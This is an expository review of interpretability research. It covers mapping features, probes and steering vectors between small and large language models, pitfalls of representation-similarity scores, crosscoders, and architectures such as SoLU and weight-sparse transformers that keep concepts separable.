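Comparing separately trained dictionaries mixes up differences between the dictionaries with differences between the models. A more direct test is to take a feature's direction in a small model, translate it into a large model's activation space and check whether it still works there. The coordinates can't be copied directly, because the two residual streams have different widths and each model develops its own coordinate system during training. *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (Chen, Merullo and colleagues, 2025) learned the translation from data.

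### Stitching two models together

Model stitching joins the early layers of one network to the late layers of another through a simple map. Chen and colleagues used affine maps, which multiply a vector by a matrix and add a constant. If $h_A$ is the small model's activation on a token and $h_B$ the large model's activation on the same token, the maps up and down are

$$T_\uparrow(h_A) = h_A P_\uparrow + b_\uparrow, \qquad T_\downarrow(h_B) = h_B P_\downarrow + b_\downarrow.$$

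Both maps were trained together on web text to reduce the sum of four squared errors. Two measure how far each mapped activation is from the other model's real activation. The other two measure how much an activation changes when it is mapped to the other model and back. Training doesn't use next-token predictions, so the stitched model's predictions are a separate check on the maps.

The table gives the average loss in predicting the next token for three pairs of models.

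| Path of the activations | Pythia 70M and 160M | GPT-2 small and medium | Gemma-2 2B and 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 3.60 | 3.07 | 2.52 |
| Large model alone | 3.14 | 2.77 | 2.36 |
| Small model, then large | 3.99 | 3.08 | 3.28 |
| Large model, then small | 4.21 | 3.35 | 2.73 |
| Small, mapped up and back down | 3.62 | 3.07 | 2.53 |
| Large, mapped down and back up | 3.29 | 2.81 | 2.66 |

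A stitched model that feeds GPT-2 small's activations into GPT-2 medium's late layers performs almost as well as GPT-2 small itself. That would be very unlikely if the two models represented text in unrelated ways. But no stitched model did better than the smaller model of its pair, and the one that joined Gemma-2 2B to 9B did much worse.

The round trip from the small model is nearly lossless, but two affine maps could make this trip without error even between unrelated models, because a wider space has room for a complete copy of a narrower one. The round trip from the large model must lose some information, because Gemma-2 9B's residual stream has 3,584 dimensions and Gemma-2 2B's has 2,304. The outputs of the map back up therefore lie in an affine subspace of at most 2,304 dimensions.

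A simpler case is a map from a plane into a room. The plane stays flat however it is tilted or stretched, so most points in the room are not on it. Similarly, the map between models reaches only a slice of the larger model's space. For a random direction in Gemma-2 9B, the closest direction within the slice would typically have a cosine similarity of 0.80 with it. Real features aren't random, and the map can favour the directions that matter most, but it can't represent a feature that lies entirely outside the slice.

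### Moving a dictionary

Chen and colleagues apply a small model's sparse autoencoder to a large model by mapping the large model's activation into the small model's activation space, running the autoencoder, and mapping the reconstruction back. Both maps are affine, so folding them into the autoencoder's weights gives a new dictionary for the large model with no further training.

The transferred dictionary reconstructs the larger model's activations poorly. In Gemma, the original leaves 0.21 of the variance in the 2B model's activations unexplained, while the transferred version leaves 0.42 in the 9B model's. The unexplained fraction rises from 0.11 to 0.39 for the GPT-2 pair and from 0.17 to 0.52 for the Pythia pair. This is partly because the rank limit lets the transferred latents detect and write only within the slice, and partly because the maps are imperfect even there.

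The transferred dictionary is more useful as a starting point for training. On Pythia 160M, it reached about 90 percent explained variance with 30 to 50 percent less computation than a dictionary with random initial weights. The directions of its latents also changed less during training, which means many of them started close to their final directions.

That saving accounts for training the maps, which takes only about 1 percent of the compute needed for a full dictionary, but not for training the small model's dictionary. Chen and colleagues estimate that the small dictionary takes about two thirds as much compute as the large one, which is more than the transfer saves. The method therefore saves compute for someone who already has the small dictionary or wants both. The head start also seems to shrink with longer training, because the fitted loss falls more slowly from the transferred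 initialization than from a random one.

### Probes and steering vectors

Transferring a single direction between models requires a less accurate map than transferring a whole dictionary. When Pythia 160M's activations were mapped into Pythia 70M's activation space, a linear probe trained on the smaller model was about as accurate on them as a probe trained on the larger model itself. Sparse probes that used a few transferred latents also beat probes that used random latents on most of eight datasets. They did badly at recognising programming languages and human languages, but retraining the classifier on the same latents fixed this, which shows that the latents still carried the information and only the classifier's weights and thresholds needed to change.

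Steering is a harder test because the model's later layers have to respond to the vector. Chen and colleagues computed a vector for each of 20 languages by subtracting the average activation on English tokens from the average on tokens of that language. They then steered each Gemma model with its own vectors and with the other model's. The table shows the percentage of answers in the intended language, for prompts that included no instruction to use it.

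| Language | 2B, own vector | 2B, vector from 9B | 9B, own vector | 9B, vector from 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 81 | 79 | 85 | 83 |
| Spanish | 74 | 69 | 80 | 69 |
| Swedish | 69 | 48 | 79 | 31 |
| Greek | 85 | 48 | 87 | 4 |
| Czech | 42 | 2 | 55 | 0 |
| French | 83 | 77 | 9 | 69 |

In the Greek row, each model has a direction that makes it answer in Greek more than 80 percent of the time, yet the small model's vector hardly works when mapped into the large one. Both models clearly represent Greek, so the problem must be in the map. Languages that are common in web text transferred better, probably because the maps were trained on more text in those languages. A failed transfer is therefore poor evidence that the other model lacks a feature.

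In the French row, Gemma-2 9B's own vector worked only 9 percent of the time. Its vectors for Italian, Dutch and Portuguese did no better, though the small model's vectors for all four languages worked well when transferred to it. The large model can evidently be steered into French, so something probably went wrong with its own vectors. Averages over all 20 languages include these cases, which makes transfer look better than it is.

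Vectors for formatting instructions, such as writing in capitals, transferred less well from small to large models. Chen and colleagues suspect this is because they computed these vectors at the end of chat prompts, next to special tokens that were absent from the maps' training data.

### Structure carries over more reliably than meaning

Chen and colleagues tested which kinds of feature transfer by having a language model rewrite sentences with the same grammar but a different meaning. For example, "I bought apples, bananas, and pears" might become "John fostered cats, dogs, and fish". They classed a latent as structural if it fires on every version, such as one for the last comma in a list, and as semantic if it fires on only some, such as one for food. For each latent, they estimated its contribution to predicting the next token in both models and correlated the two estimates.

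Structural latents mostly transferred well. Semantic ones tended to transfer either very well or hardly at all. Chen and colleagues suggest that larger models share a grammatical core with smaller ones and use their extra dimensions for increasingly specific meanings.

The experiment can't confirm the second half of this because it started from the small model's latents, so it couldn't show what the large model had added. Structural latents also fire more often and account for more of the variance that the maps learn to match, so they might transfer better even if the two models represented meaning as similarly as they represent grammar.

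### Wider gaps and other families

Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, ran a similar test on the same two Gemma models. Vectors from the 2B model made the 9B model write in capitals, talk about dogs or continue in French. On a set of multiple-choice tasks, the transferred vectors' effects correlated strongly with those of the 9B model's own vectors. Bello and colleagues explain this by proposing that all models trained on similar data share one universal set of features, and that each model's activation space is a projection of it.

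Their direct evidence for the universal set is weaker than the steering results. They fitted a linear map from the directions in a 9B model's dictionary to those in a 2B model's dictionary, and reported a total error of about 114, far below the error for random matrices. But if the 16,384 directions in the 2B dictionary have length 1, as is usual, a map fitted from unrelated directions would leave an error of about 113. The fit also pairs directions by their position in each dictionary, though separately trained dictionaries have no common order.

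Bello and colleagues left open how large a gap in size such maps can bridge. *VERS* (2026) partly answers this for Qwen3 models. A direction from the 1.7-billion-parameter model reduced the number of paragraphs in which a reasoning model expressed doubt at every size tested, up to 235 billion parameters, a 138-fold difference. A direction can transfer this far even when most of the activation does not. The study also used a tool that describes the small model's activations in words and rebuilds them from the description. The rebuilt activations kept 63 percent of the variance on the small model, but only 33 to 39 percent with maps to larger models.

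Probes seem to keep more of their performance than steering vectors when translated from one model to another. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) compared three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. Probes for truthfulness and sentiment kept 81 to 91 percent of their above-chance score in another model, while steering vectors kept 44 to 93 percent of their effect. These ranges overstate the contrast somewhat, because the probes scored near the maximum and had little room to differ.

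Steering vectors and probes also need different maps. A steering vector is a displacement, so it is transferred with the map from model A to model B. A probe $w_A$ is applied to A's activations, so transferring it requires a map $M$ from B to A. If $h_A \approx M h_B$, then $w_A \cdot h_A \approx (M^T w_A) \cdot h_B$, so the probe in B is $M^T w_A$. Someone who transfers a probe with the map from A to B may wrongly conclude that it doesn't work in B.

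*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (Murphy and Brostow, 2026) covers a wider range of sizes, with 23 language models of 160 million to 32 billion parameters. For each of many words, Murphy and Brostow found the direction in a layer along which a small push most increases the word's score in the output. They then compared how pairs of models arrange these directions. In late layers, agreement averaged 0.78 on a scale where unrelated arrangements score 0. Agreement rose with model size up to about a billion parameters, then levelled off. The score was still 0.57 when they replaced the trained layers with random ones, so some of the agreement comes from the output matrix alone.

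A single rotation, fitted on 6,000 words, mapped the directions for 300 other words from one model family to another and achieved 92 percent of the best linear map's steering performance. For words, at least, the directions in different models differ mostly by a rotation. This may not hold for concepts that don't correspond to a single word.

### How similarity scores mislead

Many studies compute a single number for how similar two networks are instead of mapping one to the other. Much of this work builds on Huh and colleagues' Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which is that models converge on a shared representation of the world as they grow. A common measure is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which runs from 0 to 1 and checks whether pairs of inputs with similar representations in one network also have similar representations in the other.

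Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that such scores can rise with network size even when the networks are unrelated. For two unrelated networks of width $d$ with evenly spread activations, ordinary CKA on $N$ inputs is about $d/(N+d)$. With 1,000 inputs, that is 0.34 at width 512 and 0.80 at width 4,096. Deeper networks score higher still when researchers report the best match over all pairs of layers, because there are more pairs. Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the inputs and measuring the scores that chance produces. After the correction, most of the convergence on measures like CKA disappeared, but networks still agreed on which inputs are nearest neighbours.

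In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) argue that the important distinction is between relations and distances. For each network, they linked all the inputs into a single tree with the shortest possible total length, then counted the links that two networks' trees shared. This measures structure across the whole dataset, and after the correction it too showed networks converging as they got larger. When they also required the lengths of the links to match, the agreement and the trend both weakened.

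Superposition causes an error in the opposite direction, as Liu and colleagues found in their study of networks that store the same features along different directions. If $A$ is the matrix of one network's feature directions and $z_i$ and $z_j$ are the feature strengths on two inputs, the similarity of the two activations is

$$(Az_i)\cdot(Az_j) = z_i^T (A^T A)\, z_j.$$

The overlaps in $A^TA$ differ between the two networks, so inputs that look alike in one may not look alike in the other. If both networks store the same $n$ features along random directions in $m$ dimensions, CKA is only about $m/(m+n)$, even with unlimited inputs. For 10,000 shared features, CKA is about 0.05 at width 512 and 0.29 at width 4,096.

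Two networks with nothing in common can therefore get a similarity score of 0.80 on a small sample, and two with identical features can score 0.05 on a large one. Both errors make wide networks look more alike than narrow ones. Shuffling the inputs corrects the falsely high scores but not the falsely low ones.

The second warning also applies to stitching, because a stitch is a linear regression. Under the same assumptions, one network's activations predict only a share $m/n$ of the variance in the other's. Real maps explain much more variance than this formula predicts for crowded layers. Sadeghi and Becker's maps between model families explained 48 to 70 percent of the variance on neutral text. A few high-variance directions may account for some of that, but the result also suggests that trained networks pack their features in related ways, as does the success of a single rotation for words.

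### One dictionary for two models

A crosscoder learns one dictionary for both models, so researchers don't have to match separate dictionaries. Each latent has a direction in each model, and the crosscoder is trained to reconstruct both models' activations from the active latents. If a latent's direction is long in one model and almost zero in the other, researchers treat its feature as exclusive to the first model.

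Training favours shared latents, because a latent that helps reconstruct both models' activations reduces the error more than one that helps with only one model. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, tested this on artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, 51 of them exclusive to each model. Every design they tried learned the exclusive concepts later than the shared ones. Their own design, which reserves some latents for each model, recovered more of the exclusive concepts but also labelled more shared ones as exclusive. On Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, it found a latent for American exceptionalism only in Llama and one for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party only in Qwen. They were also able to use the shared latents to translate a sycophancy vector from Llama to Qwen.

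*Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) reports that a standard crosscoder classed many latents as shared even though their directions in the two models were nearly perpendicular. It concludes that the method overestimates sharing. That may be right, but the angle is weak evidence for it, because two separately trained models have unrelated coordinates and a feature they share could easily have perpendicular directions.

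Joint training can also find features that separate training misses. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) trained one dictionary on three vision models and found shared concepts that did not appear in dictionaries trained on each model separately.

Neither crosscoder study compares a small model with a large one from the same family. Such a comparison could show which features only the large model has, but those features would be hard to find. They are probably rare, and dictionaries leave out rare features first. Crosscoders also learn the features that both models share before those found in only one.

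### Using a small model to search a large one

These results suggest that a researcher can look for a concept in a large model by finding its direction in a small model, where collecting activations takes much less compute, and mapping that direction to the large model. Training the maps requires no labels, so the same pair can be used for any concept. The researcher still has to test the mapped direction by probing or steering the large model. If the direction fails, the Greek example suggests retraining the maps on text that contains the concept before concluding that the large model lacks it.

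Even a mapped direction that works may capture only part of what the large model represents. If the small model's feature for capital letters has split into several finer features in the large model, the mapped direction will probably point somewhere between them. The researcher would know where to look for the finer features but would still need to separate them.

A feature that the small model never learned has no direction to map. This rules out many of the rarer facts and skills that appear only with size, which may be the ones a researcher most wants to find in a new model. The maps could still narrow the search. If a researcher maps the large model's activation down and back up and subtracts the result from the original, the remainder,

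$$h_B - T_\uparrow(T_\downarrow(h_B)),$$

should contain much of what the small model has no room for, along with the maps' own errors. Training a dictionary on this remainder would direct its latents towards features that the small model lacks. Chen and colleagues did not try this, and it would work only if those features stand out from the errors.

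## Networks trained to keep concepts apart

Researchers use probes, dictionaries and maps between models to look for features in a network that has already mixed them together. They can instead change the network or its training so that the features stay apart. Jermyn and colleagues did this in toy networks by starting the biases at negative values, with little or no increase in loss. Separating concepts is harder in language models, where the changes that do it best tend to worsen predictions or make training far more expensive.

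### Softmax linear units

A few months before their work on toy networks, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, tried a new nonlinearity for a transformer's MLP layers. An ordinary nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately. The softmax linear unit, or SoLU, makes the neurons in a layer compete:

$$\mathrm{SoLU}(x)_i = x_i\,\frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}.$$

The fraction is close to 1 for an input much larger than all the others and close to 0 for a small one, so large inputs suppress small ones. For example, SoLU turns (4, 1, 4, 1) into about (1.9, 0, 1.9, 0). SoLU also shrinks a feature less if it has its own neuron than if it is spread across several. The vectors (4, 0, 0, 0) and (2, 2, 2, 2) are equally long, but SoLU turns the first into about (3.8, 0, 0, 0) and the second into (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), which is about a quarter as long as the first result.

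SoLU alone made neurons seem much easier to interpret, but a model that used it performed only as well as an ordinary model 30 to 50 percent smaller. This loss in performance was greater for larger models. Adding a LayerNorm, a step that rescales a layer's activations to a standard size, removed the loss. With it, SoLU models of up to 64 layers and about 50 billion parameters performed as well as ordinary models between 5 percent smaller and 5 percent larger.

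Three of the researchers then rated 60 random neurons from a SoLU model and 60 from its ordinary counterpart at each of five model sizes, without knowing which models used SoLU. For each neuron, they spent a minute or two reading about 20 texts that strongly activated it, and counted it as interpretable if one rule explained at least 80 percent of its strongest activations. In models with 1 to 40 layers, about 35 percent of ordinary neurons were interpretable, compared with about 60 percent of SoLU neurons. In the 64-layer models, the figures were 33 and 42 percent, or about 20 and 25 neurons, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Elhage and colleagues suggest that the largest model's neurons may represent concepts too sophisticated to recognise in two minutes, or that something about training very deep models weakens SoLU's effect.

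The share of interpretable neurons in the ordinary models hardly changed from the one-layer model to the 64-layer model. Scores fell steeply when GPT-4 described the neurons of increasingly large models, but the two results may not conflict, because the GPT-4 test also required predicting a neuron's activation at every token, not just finding a pattern in its strongest activations.

SoLU also let the researchers interpret neurons in the first MLP layer, where they had previously made almost no progress. Some neurons in small models seemed to split into several neurons in larger ones. For example, one small model had a neuron for German words that look like English ones, while a larger model had separate neurons for particular words, such as the German "die". These informal observations are some of the most direct evidence for the neuron splitting that Gurnee and colleagues later used to explain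 their probing results.

### Features hidden in weak activations

LayerNorm probably restored performance partly by undoing SoLU's effect. Its output stays the same when all of its inputs are multiplied by the same positive number. If SoLU shrinks a feature that is spread over many neurons, LayerNorm can enlarge it again, as long as no neuron with a large activation dominates the layer. LayerNorm also cancels the sum in SoLU's denominator, because dividing every activation by that sum only changes their scale. A model that used $x_i e^{x_i}$ instead of SoLU would therefore give the same outputs, though a researcher would see different neuron activations before LayerNorm.

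Elhage and colleagues found signs of such hidden features in a neuron that seems to respond to "left" and "right", especially in descriptions of body parts. One of them sorted about a thousand examples from before and after the LayerNorm by whether they fit this pattern. Among weak activations, far more examples failed to fit after the LayerNorm than before it. The sorting was informal, not blind, and covered only one neuron, but the result is what we would expect if SoLU gave some features their own neurons and left others in small activations that later layers can still read. Someone who looked only at the activations before the LayerNorm could miss these features.

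The researchers later lost confidence in their ratings for a related reason. The ratings covered only strong activations, so a design that makes strong activations cleaner can raise the ratings even if weak activations stay mixed.

### Transformers with mostly zero weights

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI limited the connections between neurons, rather than changing how neurons respond as SoLU does. They trained transformers on Python code. After each training step, they kept the largest entries in every weight matrix and set the rest to zero. They tightened this limit gradually, usually over the first half of training, until only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero in the sparsest models. They also kept only the largest quarter of the activations at many points in the network.

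A neuron in such a model can read from and write to only a few coordinates of the residual stream, so spreading a concept over many neurons or coordinates uses up scarce connections. Rotating the residual stream would fill the weight matrices with nonzero entries, so the limit also gives the stream a privileged basis, which it lacks in an ordinary transformer.

To measure interpretability, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations, such as a single or a double quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could do it alone. They gave each component an on-off switch and adjusted the switches to reduce both the error on the task and the number of components left on. Components that were off stayed fixed at their average activation. The circuit had to reach a loss of 0.15, which means giving the right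 answer a probability of about 86 percent. Its size is the number of nonzero weights that connect the remaining components.

On average, circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted code equally well. Switching off only a circuit's components severely damaged performance on the task, which suggests that they were necessary for it.

The circuit for closing strings has nine connections. One neuron fires on any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where that value determines which closing mark the model predicts.

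Another circuit counts how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text. The researchers therefore predicted that a very long list would dilute the signal and make the model close too few brackets. The full model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. Correctly predicting new behaviour is much stronger evidence than a small circuit alone. But this circuit is harder to isolate, since its six main components have 283 connections to the rest of the network. In more complicated tasks, the model still spread some concepts over several components that also did other things.

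### Wider sparse models and their cost

For a given total number of weights, allowing fewer nonzero ones makes circuits smaller but predictions worse. Gao and colleagues found that widening a model while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same improved its predictions and made its circuits smaller. In the wider model, the same number of connections can go in more places, and each neuron has fewer of them. Longer training also improved predictions but generally made circuits larger. Similarly, units in an image classifier became harder to recognise as its accuracy rose.

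Sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of the same ability. This is partly because graphics processors work fastest on solid blocks of numbers, and the nonzero weights in sparse models are scattered. An H100 chip can perform about 989 trillion operations per second on such blocks, but only about 60 trillion on other arithmetic. Gao and colleagues therefore think that sparse models are unlikely ever to match the strongest dense ones. They also struggled to keep circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and a year later Barez and colleagues still described this as a challenge. Arora and colleagues found that neurons in ordinary models already form sparse circuits, which weakens the case for using so much extra computation.

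In *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao describes having to train a new model as a drawback that the researchers accept because the resulting circuits are so clean. To learn about existing models, they trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with maps between the two at every layer. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and mapped the change to the dense model, which became much more likely to use the other mark. The effect was weaker in a second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon. Both tests used the same four-layer dense model, so they are only early evidence that sparse models can help explain dense ones.

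### Do the small circuits describe the model?

In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the experiment with models trained on short stories and mostly confirmed that sparse models have smaller circuits. But the search can produce circuits that the model does not use. Drori invented a nonsense task in which the right continuation was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The search found a circuit of about 30 components that did this with more than 95 percent accuracy. A circuit for choosing correctly between "he" and "she" needed about ten components.

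In another task, the model had to continue sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" with "him" or "her". In the examples used to search for circuits, the two names always differed in gender, so a circuit could succeed by using either one. On sentences where both names had the same gender, the full model was still right 81 percent of the time, so it must have been using the first name. Many of the circuits were almost always wrong on those sentences.

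Drori set the switched-off components to zero instead of to their averages, which gave smaller circuits but may have made them less faithful. These results raise doubts about the search, not about sparse training, but they leave open whether the sixteenfold difference would remain if the search found only circuits the model really uses.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoid the search by examining one weight at a time on ordinary text. They set the weight to zero and note where the model's predictions change most. A language model then proposes up to 100 short rules describing when the weight matters, such as "the current word is *import* or *from*". A rule succeeds if it covers at most half of all tokens but accounts for at least three quarters of the weight's effect, and if this also holds on new text.

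| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model, trained on Python | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model, trained on stories | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model, trained on stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia 70M, dense | 0.4% |

The two story models have the same architecture, so they give the fairest comparison. Most nonzero weights in the sparse models still had no reliable rule. This may be partly because the rules could refer only to tokens in the text, so they would miss a weight whose role depends on meaning. A reliable rule describes when a weight matters, but not what it does.

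### Few active neurons, many meanings

Activation sparsity also arises in ordinary training, without any limit on weights or activations, and tends to increase with model size. According to *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (2025), larger models need a smaller share of their activations to maintain performance, though size alone does not determine the share. *BitSparse* (2026) measured activations in two models whose nonlinearity produces exact zeros. On average, 82 percent were zero in a model with 162 million parameters and 92.7 percent in one with eight billion. The models also differ in architecture, so size may not explain the whole difference. The smaller model's share of zeros started at about 50 percent and rose quickly during training.

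A network can have a smaller share of its neurons active and still have more active neurons in total, as in the Gemma 3 models that inneratom-ai studied. A small share also doesn't mean that each neuron represents only one concept, because a network can represent concepts with combinations of neurons. For example, if exactly two of a layer's ten neurons fire at a time, there are 45 possible pairs. If each pair represents a different concept, only 20 percent of the neurons are active on any input, but each neuron responds to nine concepts. The neurons for two-word phrases in Gemma 3 4B seem to work somewhat like this. Mixture-of-experts models also have few active neurons per token, but the neurons within an expert can still represent concepts in combination.

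A strict enough limit on activations may still give most neurons a single meaning. *Sparse Transformer*, which also found that neurons in wider dense models were easier to describe, trained models that keep only the $K$ most active neurons in each layer. Its main model has five layers of 8,192 neurons and keeps eight in each layer. Sorting new passages using descriptions of this model's neurons was 86.6 percent accurate, compared with 66.7 percent for a dense model of the same width and 60.5 percent for a dense model with the same loss. Because the limit sets the activations of all other neurons to exactly zero, later layers cannot recover features from them as they can with SoLU.

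The cost is width, since the dense model with the same loss had only an eighth as many neurons. Across 35 models, the loss was approximately

$$L = 1.696\,M^{-0.038}K^{-0.015},$$

where $M$ is the ratio of the MLP layer's width to the residual stream's. Reducing $K$ from 64 to 8 therefore requires layers about 2.3 times as wide to keep the same loss. Very wide layers wasted more neurons, however. With $K = 8$, 3.5 percent of neurons almost never fired in the main model, and 22.9 percent in a model twice as wide.

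When the researchers trained a dense layer to imitate a sparse one, each dense neuron mixed about 150 sparse neurons. This is a rare observation of compression creating polysemantic neurons in a model trained on real sentences. But these models learned only from simple children's stories, and text with far more concepts might need much wider layers. Gao and colleagues found that some limit on activations also helped their weight-sparse models, but that a strict limit worsened the trade-off between simple circuits and accurate predictions.

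### Suppressing monosemantic neurons

Wang and colleagues propose the opposite, suppressing monosemantic neurons, because they attribute some of the success of larger models to a decline in such neurons. They first tried this by fine-tuning models with up to 88 million parameters. In *Learning Towards Emergence*, they applied the idea to pretraining, using Pythia models with 70 million, 410 million and 2.8 billion parameters.

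During training, they calculated their Monosemanticity Score in two middle layers. For roughly the highest-scoring 2 percent of activations, they added $\log(z - \bar z)^2$ to the loss, which pushes the activation $z$ back towards the neuron's average $\bar z$. They chose 2 percent because, in their labelled data, this level gave the smallest share of suppressed activations that came from inputs outside the neuron's best label. The method added about 1.5 percent to the largest model's training time.

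On three tests of science and common sense, average accuracy rose by 1.7 to 2.3 percent when the prompt contained no worked examples, and by 1.0 to 4.7 percent when it contained five. These are relative increases, so a rise from 50 to 51 percent counts as 2 percent. The table shows the largest model's results without worked examples on these three tests and a fourth, ARC-Easy. The last column converts the differences into numbers of questions, using each test's standard size.

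| Test | Ordinary training | With suppression | Change in correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 22.5% | 23.0% | +6 of 1,172 |
| PIQA | 67.7% | 68.0% | +5 of 1,838 |
| SciQ | 79.1% | 81.5% | +24 of 1,000 |
| ARC-Easy | 52.2% | 50.4% | −43 of 2,376 |

The gains are small enough to be chance differences between training runs, and the results have no error bars. The loss on ARC-Easy is larger than the three gains combined. Wang and colleagues suggest that monosemantic neurons act like rote memory, which helps with easy questions but interferes with hard ones. But on ARC-Challenge, the harder set, both versions scored below the 25 percent expected from guessing among four options, so the result is poor evidence about reasoning. Another of their tables lists the ordinary model's score on ARC-Challenge as 23.0 percent, which would eliminate the gain. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge,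 suppression raised the largest model's score from 23.1 to 25.3 percent, still about the level of guessing.

All of these models trained for only a tenth of Pythia's usual number of steps, so any benefit might disappear with full training. The method also did not always beat dropout, a standard technique that switches off activations at random during training. In the 410-million-parameter model, dropout gave the same average gain when the prompt contained no worked examples.

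The penalty suppresses extreme activations whether or not they come from a single feature, so even a large, reliable gain would not show that monosemantic neurons had been hurting the models' performance. Wang and colleagues also applied the penalty to the outputs of whole transformer blocks, which are coordinates of the residual stream, so many of the "neurons" they suppressed may not have been monosemantic in the first place. A better test would compare their method with an equally strong penalty on randomly chosen activations, over several full training runs.
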